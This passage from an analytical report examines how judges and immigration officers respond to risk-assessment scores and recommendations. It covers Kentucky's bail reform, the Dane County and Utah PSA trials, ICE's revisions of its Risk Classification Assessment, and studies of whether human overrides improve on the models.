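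Suppose 10% of participants abscond, and a high score is three times as common among those who do. A high score then raises a participant's chance of absconding from 10% to 25%. The officer also sees that the participant wears a GPS ankle monitor and knows that absconders are twice as likely as other participants to have worn one. Treating the monitor as separate evidence raises the chance to 40%. If the score already reflected the monitor in full, the chance is still 25%, and the extra 15 percentage points come from counting the monitor twice.

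The monitor may be weak evidence about the man in any case. Perhaps an officer assigned it on his first day because the office was being cautious with new arrivals. Closer monitoring can also reveal missed check-ins that lighter supervision would have missed, and the number of violations was another input, so his score could go up without any change in his behaviour.

ICE used the score to help decide how closely to monitor people, so including their existing monitoring level as an input let an earlier decision support its own renewal. If officers usually assign monitors to people they have good reason to worry about, the monitoring level reflects some of what those officers knew, and including it may improve the predictions. That would be a reasonable argument for the input if ICE had used the score only to forecast how many people would abscond.

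An officer could have looked for evidence from outside the monitoring record, such as a lease, a letter from an employer or regular attendance at immigration court. But to know which facts were new, the officer needed a list of everything the model had counted. Officers who are told to consider "other factors" without that list may count some of the evidence twice.

### Whether police look for more

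The best-known lists of people police expected to offend give little reason to assume that officers will seek independent evidence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied 426 people on an early version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List. People on the list were no more likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suggested that some officers may have used the list to find leads in unsolved shootings.

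If so, those arrests are poor evidence that the list was right. Police who look first at listed people will find more of the offenders among them, but also more of the innocent people who seem to fit the crime. An arrest counts as independent support only if the police would have made it without the list.

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office ranked people partly on their arrest records and sent deputies to visit those it chose. The Tampa Bay Times reported in *Targeted* (2020) that people got points even for being suspects or for arrests where prosecutors dropped the charges. Deputies often turned up without a warrant or evidence of a specific crime, and some cited families for overgrown grass or missing house numbers. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit and admitted that it had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights. The deputies treated a prediction as a reason for repeated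 visits instead of checking whether it was right, and any arrest that followed would have added points.

Face recognition is a useful comparison because police can usually check whether a match has identified the right person. The Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments for *Arrested by AI* (2025) and found that 15 had arrested people on face matches without other evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of the 15 did so despite internal policies that required corroboration, which shows that a written policy is not enough, even where checking an alibi could settle the question. Because the figure counts departments rather than arrests, it doesn't show how often officers skip the check.

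Immigration officers may have even less reason to check if their agency tells them the software is conclusive. Hendrix cites a raid in which ICE's Mobile Fortify app misidentified a woman twice, although the agency had described the app's results as a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

Some police look for a second source but choose one that is prone to the same error as the software. In Detroit in 2023, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face match and the victim's selection of her photo from a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. The lineup was weak support because face recognition software searches for people who look like the suspect, so a witness is unusually likely to misidentify an innocent person the software selects.

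Detroit's police agreed to a rule on face matches in 2024 as part of a settlement with Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested. Officers may not arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match plus a lineup that directly followed from it. They need other reliable evidence. A comparable rule for risk scores would bar officers from citing the model's own inputs, or anything they noticed only because of the flag, as the additional evidence for a stop or detention.

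## How judges respond to scores

A rule like that in *Loomis* assumes that a judge can consider a risk score and still reach an independent decision. Researchers have tested this by measuring how judges' decisions changed after a court introduced scores or recommendations, or by comparing decisions in randomised trials where judges saw the score in only some cases.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

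In Kentucky in 2011, judges made bail decisions by phone. Within 24 hours of a booking, a court officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could also mention whether the defendant was at low, moderate or high risk.

These levels came from 12 yes-or-no questions, together worth up to 24 points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and having no verified local address added 2. A total of 5 or less meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Judges heard the level but not the points.

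House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that the law would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 to match what judges already did.

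Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) was the first study of this reform, and one of the first to contrast what risk tools do in theory with what they do in practice. It measured the effect of the whole reform. The law was about 150 pages long and also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed which defendants came before a judge. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright dropped the offences covered by the citation rule. That left about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, a period when the points table did not change.

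High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so their outcomes show roughly what would have happened to other defendants without one. Compared with them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, an increase of about 50% over the starting rate of 31%.

Of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, judges released about 15 without money bail because of the reform and would have released about 31 others that way anyway. They overrode the recommendation to release without money bail for the other 54. Kentucky's reform therefore changed about one decision in seven, but someone who looked only at the overrides would conclude that judges ignored the recommendation.

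Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, who had nearly the same score. After the reform, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the reform, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because people just above the line more often had a felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of release without money bail for people just above the line.

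Some judges may not have heard the risk level until the law required it, so part of the 6.2 points could be due to the prediction rather than the recommendation. Albright tested this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the reform and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After this correction, the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40% for these borderline defendants.

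The clearest evidence comes from people with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors. Telling a judge that such a person is low risk adds no information, yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The study's main weakness is that it has less than three months of data from before the reform, so its estimate of the earlier 6.5-point gap is imprecise. It also measures what judges ordered, which may differ from how long people spent in jail.

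### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed what a mistake would cost the judge. The public can blame a judge for a mistaken release but rarely learns of a mistaken detention. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detention to the judge

Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge rates the harm of detaining him at 10. The expected harm of setting money bail is then 5. If he has a 30% chance of misconduct and the judge would face blame worth 20 for it, the expected blame for releasing him is 6, so she sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. She can point to the law if he reoffends, so the blame falls to 15. The expected blame drops to 4.5 and she releases him, although her estimate of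 his risk is still 30%.

Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". She also cites a report that judges in New York routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. For the same reason, officials risk more blame if they ignore a recommendation to detain. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and some of the anger was about the mismatch between his bail and his risk assessment.

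The Kentucky data suggest that the recommendation did more than tell judges the risk level. Most judges already knew the level, so that information alone should have changed very little. The data are weaker evidence that judges followed the recommendation to avoid blame. Judges may also have followed it because they respected the legislature, or because release had become the default and overriding it took a little effort, and either motive would produce the same increase. Because the recommendation had the authority of a statute, judges might respond less to one from a county committee or a software company.

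### Judges before elections

If fear of blame influences judges, they should be more reluctant to ignore a recommendation to detain when voters are paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this with judges who faced competitive partisan elections.

Angelova and colleagues' sample has 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017, and the other 38 served as a comparison group. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, but judges released 67% of those defendants. They also detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing, so they overrode it in 23% of all cases, according to the study's online appendix.

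Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The judges were probably responding to the election, since nothing suggests that the algorithm became more accurate for those few months.

This fits the blame account, but also a simpler one. A judge who wants to look tough before an election will probably start by jailing the riskiest defendants, who are the people the algorithm recommends detaining. She might have jailed the same people without the algorithm. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to compare these judges with similar ones who faced an election without the algorithm's recommendations.

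Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. That seems right, but any benefit would have been hard to detect. If judges detained an extra 10 of every 100 high-risk defendants, and 4 of those 10 would otherwise have committed misconduct, misconduct would fall by less than one case per 100 defendants overall, because high-risk defendants are a fifth of the total.

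### Two randomised trials

A policy change or an election can alter several things at once. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance determines whether the judge sees the score.

At a defendant's first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry, so a defendant with cash bail had to deposit the full amount with the court to be released. The interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* cover 1,891 first arrests. In about half of them, the judge received the PSA scores along with a recommendation based on local policy.

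The Utah trial described in *Triage Score* was five times as large, with 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges held no hearings. They logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, they also received the PSA with its recommendation. The trial left out an unknown number of people because Utah's software could not read their records from other states.

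The table compares the two trials, using the case counts and percentages that each paper reports.

| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matches the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Release without cash bail, all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Release without cash bail when the PSA recommends it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
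| Release without cash bail when it does not | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

The PSA moved judges towards its recommendation by about the same amount in Dane County (5.6 points) and Utah (6 points). This is a little surprising, because Utah's judges had much less information.

The PSA affected release differently in Dane County and Utah. In Dane County, the judge released 705 people without cash bail in each group. The PSA made the judge harsher with people it marked for cash bail and slightly more lenient with everyone else, and the two shifts cancelled out. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, which were to release about two thirds of defendants without cash bail. When judges saw the recommendations, they released more of those defendants without cash bail and hardly changed their treatment of anyone else. Release without cash bail rose by 29% overall, far more than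 chance would produce in a trial of that size.

Judges in both places changed their decisions most where they had disagreed most with the PSA. The blame account would predict this, since a judge is easier to blame for a bad outcome after departing from a recommendation than after following it. But the judges may instead have learned something from the scores. The trials cannot separate these explanations because judges received the scores and the recommendation together.

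Both trials may also understate the effect. A judge who sees the PSA in half of cases can learn which factors it uses and start to weigh them the same way in the other half, which would reduce the measured difference between the two groups.

### Whether the decisions improved

A judge can err by releasing someone who then gets into trouble, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have been fine without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but a randomised trial can show whether it became more or less common.

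Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and the judge releases 700 in each. Of those released, 560 stay out of trouble without the PSA and 590 with it. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The PSA group has 30 more of them among the released, so it must have about 30 fewer among those who got cash bail. With the PSA, the judge therefore released about 30 fewer people who got into trouble and imposed cash bail on about 30 fewer who would have stayed out of it, even though the total number of needless bail orders remains unknown.

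In Dane County, this method showed no significant change in the judge's error rate. It could give only a range for the difference between the judge's error rate and that of the PSA recommendation alone, because nobody knows how people would have behaved without cash bail when the PSA recommended release but the judge required cash. Even so, the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge on missed hearings and new violence, whether or not the judge had seen it. A large language model tested in place of the judge also did worse, but that test was done in 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

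The PSA's extra errors were mostly recommendations for unnecessary cash bail. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the unaided judge imposed it in 25%. The local policy for turning scores into recommendations is partly at fault, and the county could change that policy without changing the scores.

For Utah, *Triage Score* finds that whether judges did better with or without the PSA depends on how much harm each outcome does. The researchers set the harm of a new arrest after release at 1 and tried different values for the harm of cash bail and of an arrest after cash bail. They also added a penalty for "regret", which applies, for example, when a judge demands cash from someone who would have avoided a new arrest without it. The more harm they assumed cash bail does, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA. This makes sense, since the PSA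 led Utah's judges to use cash bail less. Adding some regret also tended to favour the PSA, but the advantage levelled off as the penalty grew.

Combining the paper's raw rearrest rates across case types gives a rough two-year rate of 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So about 5 more defendants in every 100 avoided cash bail, with no clear change in rearrests. That is a better result than Dane County's, at least for anyone who thinks cash bail does real harm.

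### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the tool in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise.

Judges often departed from the tool's advice. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool advised. Race also predicted departures, with longer sentences for Black offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group, though it is hard to be sure because judges may have known relevant facts missing from the data. A court that kept no record of overrides could not detect the pattern.

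A judge can reasonably depart from a risk score because of a person's age. Young people reoffend more, so a tool that only predicts will rate them as higher risk, while a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame. Judges also disagree with each other about age. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and found two who differed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

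Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool's advice to keep someone out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges were good at spotting the more dangerous ones, the real increase in reoffending would have been larger.

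The tool's influence on Virginia's judges faded over time. They may have learned where its advice was poor, or just gone back to their old habits.

### How modest the effects are

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. Their evidence is mainly the Dane County trial, frequent overrides and the tools' fading influence in Virginia. They also cite some laboratory evidence, including an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

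They mistakenly write that judges in the Dane County trial who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% of the time when the judge had. Nearly all of the agreement that looks like following the tool would therefore have happened without it.

"Modest" fits the Dane County results but poorly describes those from Kentucky and Utah. The review's list of studies includes neither Kentucky paper, and the review does not cover the Utah trial. Some of the effects it does cite also look more than modest. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found that risk tools reduced incarceration with an odds ratio of 0.63, which the review calls a small reduction. If a court would otherwise jail 50% of defendants, that ratio would lower the figure to 39%. More than half of the 22 studies had a serious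 risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect.

The size of the effect also depends on how far the recommendations differ from existing practice. If a tool recommends what judges already do, they could follow it every time and nothing would change. A small change in outcomes is therefore weak evidence that judges decide independently of the tool. Kentucky's law and Utah's PSA both recommended far more release than judges were used to granting, so following the recommendations could have changed outcomes substantially.

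These studies have not shown that judges over-rely on scores, but they could easily have missed it. In Dane County, the PSA changed about 6 in every 100 decisions. If 5 of those 6 changes were for the worse and one was for the better, that would be serious automation bias, but errors would rise by only 4 per 100 cases. The trial probably could not have detected that increase. With about 945 cases in each group and an error rate of around 30%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points even if researchers could observe every mistake, and it is wider in practice because they can't.

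Frequent overrides are not conclusive either, as Kentucky showed. An override also doesn't show good judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Results from one courthouse may not hold in another. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases in Harris County and found that magistrates reached the same result as their own earlier decisions 76% of the time but agreed with one another only about 55% of the time. Magistrates who disagree this often about similar defendants may also differ in how they treat a score, so a few may defer to it heavily even if the average magistrate does not.

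The most direct evidence of over-reliance is still Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines, because an arithmetic mistake contains no information about the offender. Guidelines are not risk scores, though, and carry more legal weight than most risk scores do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the study as an example of anchoring in human judges but leave it out of their evidence on how judges respond to decision aids.

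## How enforcement officers respond to scores

ICE officers decide whether people facing deportation stay in custody. They weigh the same risks of flight and danger as a bail judge, but unlike a judge, they have a supervisor who reviews each decision and can reverse it. Most of the evidence on how they respond to scores comes from the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA). ICE repeatedly revised the tool while officers were using it, so researchers can see how decisions changed when the recommendations did.

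### How the RCA reaches a recommendation

ICE began testing the RCA in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. The scoring rules stayed secret until Evans and Koulish published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), after more than six years of records requests and litigation.

An officer starts by recording anything that would make detention unusually harmful, such as pregnancy or a serious illness. The software then checks whether the law requires detention regardless of risk. Next it calculates a danger score, based mainly on criminal records, and a flight risk score, based mainly on an interview. A settled address or family nearby lowers the flight risk score. The software converts each score into low, medium or high and looks up the pair of levels in a grid. In the first version, the result was release, detention with the option of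 bond, or no recommendation, which left the choice to a supervisor. The software recommended release only for people rated low on both danger and flight risk.

Some of the weights are hard to defend as estimates of risk. A drink-driving charge, even without a conviction, added seven points for danger, as many as a charge of intentional homicide. Yet the same software used drink-driving's ordinary, low severity score when it calculated how secure a detention centre the person needed. Evans and Koulish conclude that the designers knew the offence did not make people that dangerous and gave it extra weight because it was an enforcement priority.

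Suppose ICE arrests a man after his second unlicensed-driving offence in five years. He entered the country in 2005, has a valid government identity card and has lived for two years with his wife, a US citizen. The table shows how the published rules apply to him.

| Version | Danger | Flight risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4 points, low | −5 points, low | Release |
| 2014 | 4 points, medium | −10 points, low | None; the supervisor decides |
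| From February 2015 | 0 points, low | −3 points or fewer, low | Release |

The man's details are the same in every row. In 2014 ICE lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 points to 3, which moved him up a level. In 2015 it stopped counting ordinary traffic offences, a sensible correction because many states refuse licences to people who can't prove their immigration status.

The 2015 version was much worse at measuring flight risk. It gave 14 points to anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014, and 9 points were enough for a high level. Community ties could remove at most 6 points, so no recent arrival could get a low level. A history of absconding no longer counted. The cut-off date came from the Obama administration's list of enforcement priorities, and Evans and Koulish point out that a recent arrival is not necessarily likely to flee.

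### Changing the tool to suit the officers

Officers and supervisors disagreed with the RCA from the start. The table, drawn from Evans and Koulish, compares the RCA's recommendations within a month of its national launch with supervisors' decisions.

| | RCA | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Detention without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detention with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| No recommendation | 20% | not applicable |

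Supervisors mostly used their discretion to refuse bond. But they also released about twelve times as many people as the RCA recommended for release, so in at least nine in ten of those releases, the software had recommended detention or made no recommendation.

*U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, covers 228,095 decisions up to the end of 2013. Officers overrode the RCA's recommendation in 21.9% of them. This rate understates how often officers disagreed, because the RCA made no recommendation in another 18.4% of decisions. Without those decisions, the rate is about 27%.

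Some of these overrides corrected a fault in the tool. The most common cause was expedited removal, a fast procedure for which the law requires detention. The RCA recommended bond in these cases, and supervisors removed it. The second most common cause was drink-driving, where the overrides reflected local custom. Some field offices detained everyone with a drink-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had told its staff that the RCA did not replace local guidance on bond, so a supervisor could override the RCA's recommendation for a whole category of people without looking closely at any of their cases.

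ICE treated the overrides as a problem with the software. In August 2013 it made detention automatic in expedited removal cases. In January 2014 it changed the scores and the grid, and headquarters told field offices that the aim was to match more closely the decisions officers were already making. The new version recommended detention for more people with criminal records and release for more people with community ties and no record. ICE told the inspector general that overrides had fallen to 7.6% between January and August 2014.

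The DHS OIG report criticized ICE's measures, which showed whether the RCA's recommendations matched what officers would have done anyway. ICE did not track how many people absconded after the RCA recommended their release, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people whom ICE had refused to release. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the RCA's weights and received none.

An agency can therefore cut its override rate by two thirds without any officer changing a decision. Much of the drop to 7.6% came from changes to the software, but a reader who saw only that figure might think officers were deferring to the scores.

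In February 2015, ICE removed bond from the recommendations its risk assessment software could make. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examined the New York field office's decisions about people whom the law allowed it to release. The share detained without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015. Bond fell from 14% of decisions to 2%, and only one person received it in 2016. New enforcement priorities also changed whom ICE arrested in those years, so the software change cannot account for the whole shift. But bond remained legal throughout, and any supervisor could have set it.

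### The end of "release"

In January 2017 President Trump signed executive orders on immigration enforcement, and in February his homeland security secretary told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. On 5 June ICE removed "release" from the RCA's possible recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security told the news site Quartz that it made the change to align the tool with the executive order on border security (quoted in Defense One, 2018). An ICE spokesman stressed that deportation officers always make the final decision (Vice, *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*).

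Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, tested how much that final decision mattered. The RCA could originally recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. After it lost the option to recommend release, it made referrals two-thirds less often and recommended detention in more than 90% of all cases. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

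Hausman's method is a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made shortly before a change with decisions made shortly after it. Suppose the release rate fell from 11% in March to 10.5% in April and 10% in May (invented figures). If that trend continued, the June rate would be 9.5%. If the actual June rate is 5%, the change accounts for the difference of 4.5 percentage points, provided that nothing else affecting releases happened at the same time.

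Albright compared Kentucky defendants on either side of a risk cutoff who faced the same law on the same day. But the people ICE arrests in May may differ from those it arrests in June, because the agency can change whom it looks for. The trend line largely accounts for a gradual change, but a sudden one in early June would look like an effect of the software.

The more serious limit is that ICE changed the flight-risk scores and the recommendations at the same time, and Hausman could not measure how much each contributed. An officer who detained somebody in July may have been following the recommendation to detain or reacting to a higher risk level beside it. Referrals to supervisors also fell by two-thirds. In 2013, most releases came from cases without a release recommendation. If supervisors were still releasing many of the people referred to them in 2017, the drop in referrals would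 have reduced releases even among officers who ignored the recommendations.

ICE's change altered about 5 decisions in every 100, while Kentucky's recommendation to release altered about 15. But ICE had been releasing only 10 people in every 100, so the change cut its releases by half.

### Overrides in one direction

Before June 2017, ICE officers overrode well over half of recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. Ending the release recommendation did not have an even larger effect because most people who had received one were not released anyway.

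Judges behave differently from enforcement officers. Hausman knows of no court in which judges almost always follow a tool's advice to detain. In the court with contested elections described earlier, judges rejected most recommendations to detain. In Virginia, he notes, judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert offenders from prison and 27% of recommendations against diversion.

After the change, the RCA recommended detention for nearly everyone, so a "detain" recommendation carried much less information. Officers who weighed each case for themselves should have begun rejecting that recommendation far more often, but they rejected it only slightly more often. When they did order a release, their supervisors became more likely to reverse them, so supervisory review, which was meant to catch mistakes, mainly caught departures from the software's recommendations.

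*The Human Factor*, a working paper by Koulish and Calvo (2019), also found that officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. As the 2016 presidential election approached, objections rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although the version of the RCA did not change. Unlike the elected judges, these officers did not face voters, but their union had endorsed a candidate, and Koulish and Calvo found a measurable effect in the days after the endorsement.

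They overstate this evidence by calling it conclusive. ICE did not assign cases to officers at random, and the people it arrested in October 2016 may have differed from those it arrested a year earlier in ways the records don't show. The swings do rule out the idea that officers settle into a fixed habit of accepting whatever the screen recommends.

### New York in 2017

According to Koulish and Evans, New York's records show that supervisors overrode the software's recommendation for about 15% of people with a low danger level in February 2017 and almost 40% by May. The rate fell sharply in June, when the new version of the software arrived.

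The fall in overrides was largely automatic. Detaining a low-risk man counted as overriding the RCA in May but as following it in July. Even if supervisors made identical decisions in both months, an audit of overrides would make it look as if they had suddenly come to trust the software.

Koulish and Evans argue that officers in effect trained the algorithm by rejecting its advice until ICE gave them advice they would accept. Hausman found that the algorithm influenced officers' decisions, which is compatible with that argument. By May 2017, New York's supervisors were already detaining many people against the RCA's advice, and removing the "release" recommendation then led them to detain people they would still have released. Until early 2015, ICE released between 50% and 70% of people in New York rated low for both flight risk and danger. It released 30% to 40% after that year's changes,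 and fewer than 5% under the 2017 versions.

ICE kept the results of its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) from people in detention, their lawyers and the immigration judges who could review their cases. In a 2020 lawsuit against ICE's New York office, the New York Civil Liberties Union filed an analysis of ICE data which found that the RCA stopped recommending bond in about February 2015 and release in about June 2017 (NYCLU, 2020). In March 2020, a federal judge ordered the office to return to deciding each case individually. Officers who always reach the same answer do not meet the law's requirement for an individual assessment in discretionary detention cases.

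### What is left to decide

A later inspector general's report, summarised in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, found that ICE had disbanded the office overseeing the RCA and given the job to nobody else. This happened in January 2017, five months before ICE removed "release" as a recommendation. The report also found that ICE had no policy to prompt officers to complete the assessments.

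In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the RCA recommended detention for 339,478 people and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3%, HSToday reports. The RCA had rated nearly all of those released a high flight risk, but only 328 a high danger. The inspector general checked 266 of the releases and found that 190 lacked a sufficient written justification. This is a fair criticism of the record-keeping, but the check covered only people whom officers released against the RCA's advice, so it could not identify anyone wrongly detained on that advice.

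In July 2025 ICE narrowed the choice further by telling officers to treat people who had entered the country without inspection as subject to mandatory detention while their cases were pending, even if they had arrived decades earlier. That September the Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets precedent for immigration judges, held that the judges could not grant these people bond. Federal courts have disagreed about whether the law permits this.

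Where ICE applies the policy, the officer mainly has to establish how the person entered. Parole, a discretionary form of release, remains possible, but flight risk and danger no longer determine whether detention is the default. The RCA already recommended detention for people subject to mandatory detention, whatever their scores. Even if the man in the earlier example were rated low for both risks and the officer agreed, the officer could still have no power to release him on bond. People who overstayed a visa fall outside the policy, so an officer can still weigh their risk.

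### Police and pretrial staff

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports a violent partner will be attacked again. The officer fills in a questionnaire, gets a risk level and may raise it. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers nearly always kept the level, though they supply the answers themselves and may think the level is right. VioGén is still a useful contrast with the RCA, because here a low score is the dangerous one for the officer to accept. That officers rarely raise the level suggests that fear of a visible tragedy is not enough to make them override a score.

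In some US courts, pretrial staff can override a tool by changing its recommendation before passing it to the judge (Riley, 2024). A judge who follows the changed recommendation is following the staff's decision, perhaps without knowing it. Researchers who compare the judge's ruling only with the recommendation in the file will mistake the staff's influence for the tool's, so they also need the tool's original output.

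The extreme case is the policing platform in Xinjiang, in western China, which combined surveillance records and flagged people as suspicious. Police bulletins from 2017, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, instructed local officials to check flagged people individually. If officials could not rule out suspicion, they were to send the person for "training", which meant an internment camp. The bulletins record thousands of flagged people going to the camps in a single week. The individual checks put a human in the loop but reversed the burden of proof, since officials needed evidence to leave a flagged person alone rather than to detain them.

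### Why officers follow

Hausman suggests that hierarchy explains the near-absence of overrides in favour of release. ICE officers answer to supervisors, and the supervisors' reversals after June 2017 fit this explanation well. An officer who expects to be reversed has little reason to spend time justifying a release.

Immigration judges are a rough comparison group, since they are outside ICE's chain of command and don't see the RCA's result. Evans and Koulish cite figures that judges have denied bond in about 54% of custody hearings since 2001, whereas ICE's New York office detained 98% of eligible people without bond in 2018. The gap is suggestive at best, because people who get a hearing, often with a lawyer, may have stronger cases than those who don't.

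Obedience alone can't explain how officers behaved, though. Headquarters spent years recommending release for low-risk people, and officers rejected most of that advice. Some ICE agents sued the Obama administration in 2012 over its more lenient policies. Officers seem to have followed the practice of their own field office, which headquarters had told them they could put ahead of the RCA. When the software recommended detention and local practice also favored it, almost nobody objected.

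Fear of blame would produce the same lopsided pattern, because a mistaken release is easier to notice than a mistaken detention. In Albright's account of Kentucky, a recommendation to release shifted some of the blame to the legislature. The RCA's recommendation apparently protected ICE officers much less, since they rejected it more often than not. They may have thought that a software result would not shield them from blame, or they may have preferred detention regardless of the consequences for themselves. Override rates would look the same in either case. Interviews might help to distinguish the two explanations, as might comparing offices before and after a released person commits a widely reported crime.

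Agency policy is the best explanation for the timing. Officers had been hearing since February 2017 that leadership wanted more detention, and New York's overrides rose accordingly. When ICE then deleted "release", an officer could reasonably have read the deletion as an instruction. If so, following the RCA was not automation bias, because the officer may have known the tool's limits and followed it because management seemed to want that. Training officers to be sceptical of algorithms would not address this. Hausman recommends that agencies make such changes openly, as they would have to if they put the same policy in a memo.

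Workload probably adds to the effect. The DHS OIG report found that the RCA lengthened each interview by 15 to 30 minutes and could add several hours to intake once two levels of review were included. Supervisors saw the risk levels and the recommendation on screen. They could open the factors behind them but did not have to, and they had to write an explanation only if they disagreed, so agreeing was always quicker. But officers wrote thousands of explanations for overrides towards detention, which take as long to write as explanations for overrides towards release.

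ICE let its busiest offices postpone the RCA for up to five days, so officers there made an informal assessment at intake and ran the software afterwards. The score could therefore arrive too late to influence the first decision, and an officer whose earlier assessment matched the score had not deferred to it.

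## Whether overrides improve on the model

ICE counted its officers' overrides but did not check whether they were right. Human review improves on a score only if overrides do better than chance.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

The most thorough test of overrides is by Angelova and colleagues, who examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report that scored the defendant's risk of missing a hearing and risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. Of those defendants, 54% were released anyway, while 12% of the people it recommended releasing stayed in jail.

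A judge may override the algorithm because she agrees with its ranking of defendants but wants to release more or fewer of them, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss a hearing or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15%. The fair comparison is with the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 10 of those would have missed a hearing or been arrested again, a rate of 12.5%, the judge's departures from the ranking raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

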